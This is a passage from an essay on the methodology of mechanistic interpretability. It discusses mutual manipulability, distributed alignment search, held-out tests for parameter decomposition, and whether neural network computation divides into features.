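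Applied to networks, this two-way test excludes two things that a one-way test would accept. The disconnected "blue" neuron changes when the text changes, but changing it has no effect on the output. Changing the constant $c$ in the network that outputs $u + c$ alters the output, but nothing that happens on ordinary inputs alters $c$. Two redundant copies would still fail if we tested them one at a time.

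Critics object that a phenomenon isn't separate from its parts, so changing one can't strictly *cause* a change in the other. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) argues that we can't consistently accept all of Craver's account, Woodward's theory and the usual arguments against causation between levels. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) by amending the account so that a part is relevant if it lies causally between the phenomenon's beginning and its end. In a network, that means lying on a causal path from input to output, which is close to the recursive definition above.

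Craver and colleagues say that the amendment keeps the spirit of the original without the confusion, but Baumgartner and Casini dispute this in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, the amendment does remove the incoherence, but only by turning the relation between a mechanism and its parts into ordinary causal mediation.

This loses little for someone who wants to know whether the network uses a neuron, because they were asking about causal mediation. It matters more for high-level variables. In the network for hierarchical equality, the four neurons play the role of the variable for whether the first pair matches, rather than causing it. Setting the neurons and setting the variable are the same intervention described in two ways. The neurons lie between input and output under either description, so their position there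 can't justify choosing one description over the other.

### Fitting an alignment to a hypothesis

Distributed alignment search looks more circular. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which uses it to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs. The researchers choose both the algorithm and the pairs, and they train the subspace to make the network agree with the algorithm, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the network implements it.

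But the search for an alignment can fail. On the hierarchical equality task, it supported only one of two correct algorithms, whereas a circular argument would have supported both. Choosing a hypothesis in advance is normal in science, and so is fitting a model to data, as long as the final test is run on data not used in the fitting. The price-tag subspaces in Alpaca passed such a test, and the alignment with a random network failed it.

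Researchers can hold out interventions as well as inputs. For hierarchical equality, they could train on interchanges that change one variable and test on those that change both. Training would not guarantee success on the test, because two subspaces that each work when swapped alone might interfere with each other when swapped together.

The charge of circularity holds against unrestricted alignment maps, which can make practically any algorithm fit. It also partly holds against the usual remedy of allowing only rotations. If every search uses rotations, every feature found will be a linear subspace, so even many successes won't show that networks' features are generally linear. Each success can still show that a particular network stores a particular variable this way, since the search could have failed. Held-out tests can't distinguish between two algorithms that both pass them.

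### Features before circuits, or circuits before features

The procedural circle concerns the order in which we learn things. The standard plan is to decompose activations into features first and then work out how they interact. But if a feature is something the network uses, we need to know a good deal about the later computation to tell a good decomposition from a bad one, and we had hoped to learn about that computation from the features.

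This circularity would be a serious problem only if we had to get either the units or their organisation completely right before starting on the other. Researchers can start with a provisional unit and revise it as the organisation becomes clearer, as Hu and colleagues advise. One of their examples is a motor area, found in both hemispheres of the mouse brain, that is active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced it in both, the activity didn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. The researchers had started with a very crude unit, half of the area, and the experiments showed that the halves are partly redundant modules that can restore each other's activity.

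Another option is to solve for the features and the computation together. The equations $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$ each describe one unknown in terms of the other, but together they have exactly one solution. Jacobian sparse autoencoders take a similar approach by learning two sets of features and the connections between them at the same time. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, so it doesn't have to define the features or the computation first.

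But with only the equation $x + y = 5$, there would be infinitely many solutions, and a back-and-forth search would settle on whichever one it reached first. Suppose a layer passes on colour and shape unchanged. We want directions for its input and output that make the connections as sparse as possible, measured by the sum of the Jacobian's absolute entries:

| Input directions | Output directions | Sum |
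|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour and shape | 2 |
| Diagonals | Diagonals | 2 |
| Diagonals | Colour and shape | 2.83 |

Someone who starts with the diagonals for the input will choose diagonals for the output, and on returning to the input will find no reason to change. Someone who starts with colour and shape will find no reason to change either. Choosing between the two requires something from outside the loop, such as a later unit that responds only to colour. Revising features and circuits in turn is a good answer to the objection that nobody can begin, but two people who do it carefully may end up with different features.

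### Training on the test

Parameter decomposition trains its components so that ablating the ones with low causal importance leaves the network's output unchanged. Observing this result after training shows that the training worked, but not that the components are mechanisms.

For example, the lookup table for a network that doubles its input passes a weak version of the test on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. On the input 4, however, none of the table's components is marked as needed, and removing them all gives an output of 0 instead of 8.

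The remedy is again to test on something that training didn't cover. New inputs are the minimum, but new interventions give better evidence. The best example so far is Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of write directions, which was a small test but could easily have failed.

A decomposition can also fail the test it was trained to pass, as the one by Bushnaq and colleagues did when the adversary had more steps. This counts against the decomposition, but is also a reason to take the test seriously, because it shows that training does not guarantee a pass.

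Bushnaq and colleagues got different subcomponents from different training runs, which is harder to deal with. If two decompositions do equally well on new inputs and new ablations, more tests of the same kind won't show which one contains the network's mechanisms.

### Several sets of units, or none

Defining a feature's use in terms of the network's output, or of a capacity, stops the regress of definitions. Held-out tests address the suspicion that fitting the features guarantees success. More than one set of features may still pass, which is a defect only if there was supposed to be a single set.

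Joshi and colleagues contrast interpretability with causal representation learning, which assumes that a list of hidden factors $z$ generated the data through some function, $x = g(z)$. A method in that field succeeds if it recovers the list. No one specifies a list of features for a language model before training it. Joshi and colleagues think that the competing meanings of "feature" reflect real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

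Williams and colleagues draw a more relaxed conclusion. Sparse autoencoders with different settings can divide the same activity more or less finely, which often worries researchers. Williams and colleagues see this as a problem only for those who expect a single true decomposition. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as one simple activity or explain it by describing ion channels opening and closing, and neither description has a better claim to be the mechanism. This is a good answer to disagreements about fineness, but it's less convincing for the third neuron and the dormant diagonal, which are at the same level and give conflicting accounts of the signal's route.

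A deeper doubt is whether a network's computation divides into features at all. There is good evidence that networks represent many things along directions in activation space, but it doesn't follow that everything a network does consists of operations on meaningful directions. Sceptics of this stronger claim point out that it could start another regress. If a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to know how that feature becomes active on Arabic text. It might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, and these are very different computations.

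The explanation has to end somewhere in operations that don't depend on a further representation. A chess player who keeps an internal picture of the board still has to choose a move, which is about as hard as choosing one on the real board. At some point the rules must be built into how the system works, and there may be no state that represents the rule about knights. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. Similarly, when a chess program selects a move after searching through thousands of continuations, it may contain no quantity that represents the reason for that choice. If much of what a language model does is like this, circuits are more basic than features, which circuits only sometimes produce.

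Definitions by use can accommodate some of this, because they don't require a feature to match a human concept. A counter that tracks steps in an internal procedure would qualify, even though it corresponds to nothing in the text. Parameter decomposition can accommodate more, because a component of the weights could apply the rule about knights without any activation representing that rule. But Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they assume real networks have the kind of mechanisms they look for.

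If that assumption is wrong, no set of quantities fits the definition. Lewis's example of a term that fails this way is "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He also held that the terms a single theory introduces together either all refer to something or all fail to, so one theory of all of a model's features could fail as a whole because much of the model had no such units. If features are instead defined for one capacity at a time, as Cummins does with functions, the features behind a model's choice of pronouns could be real even if nothing similar explains how it plays chess.
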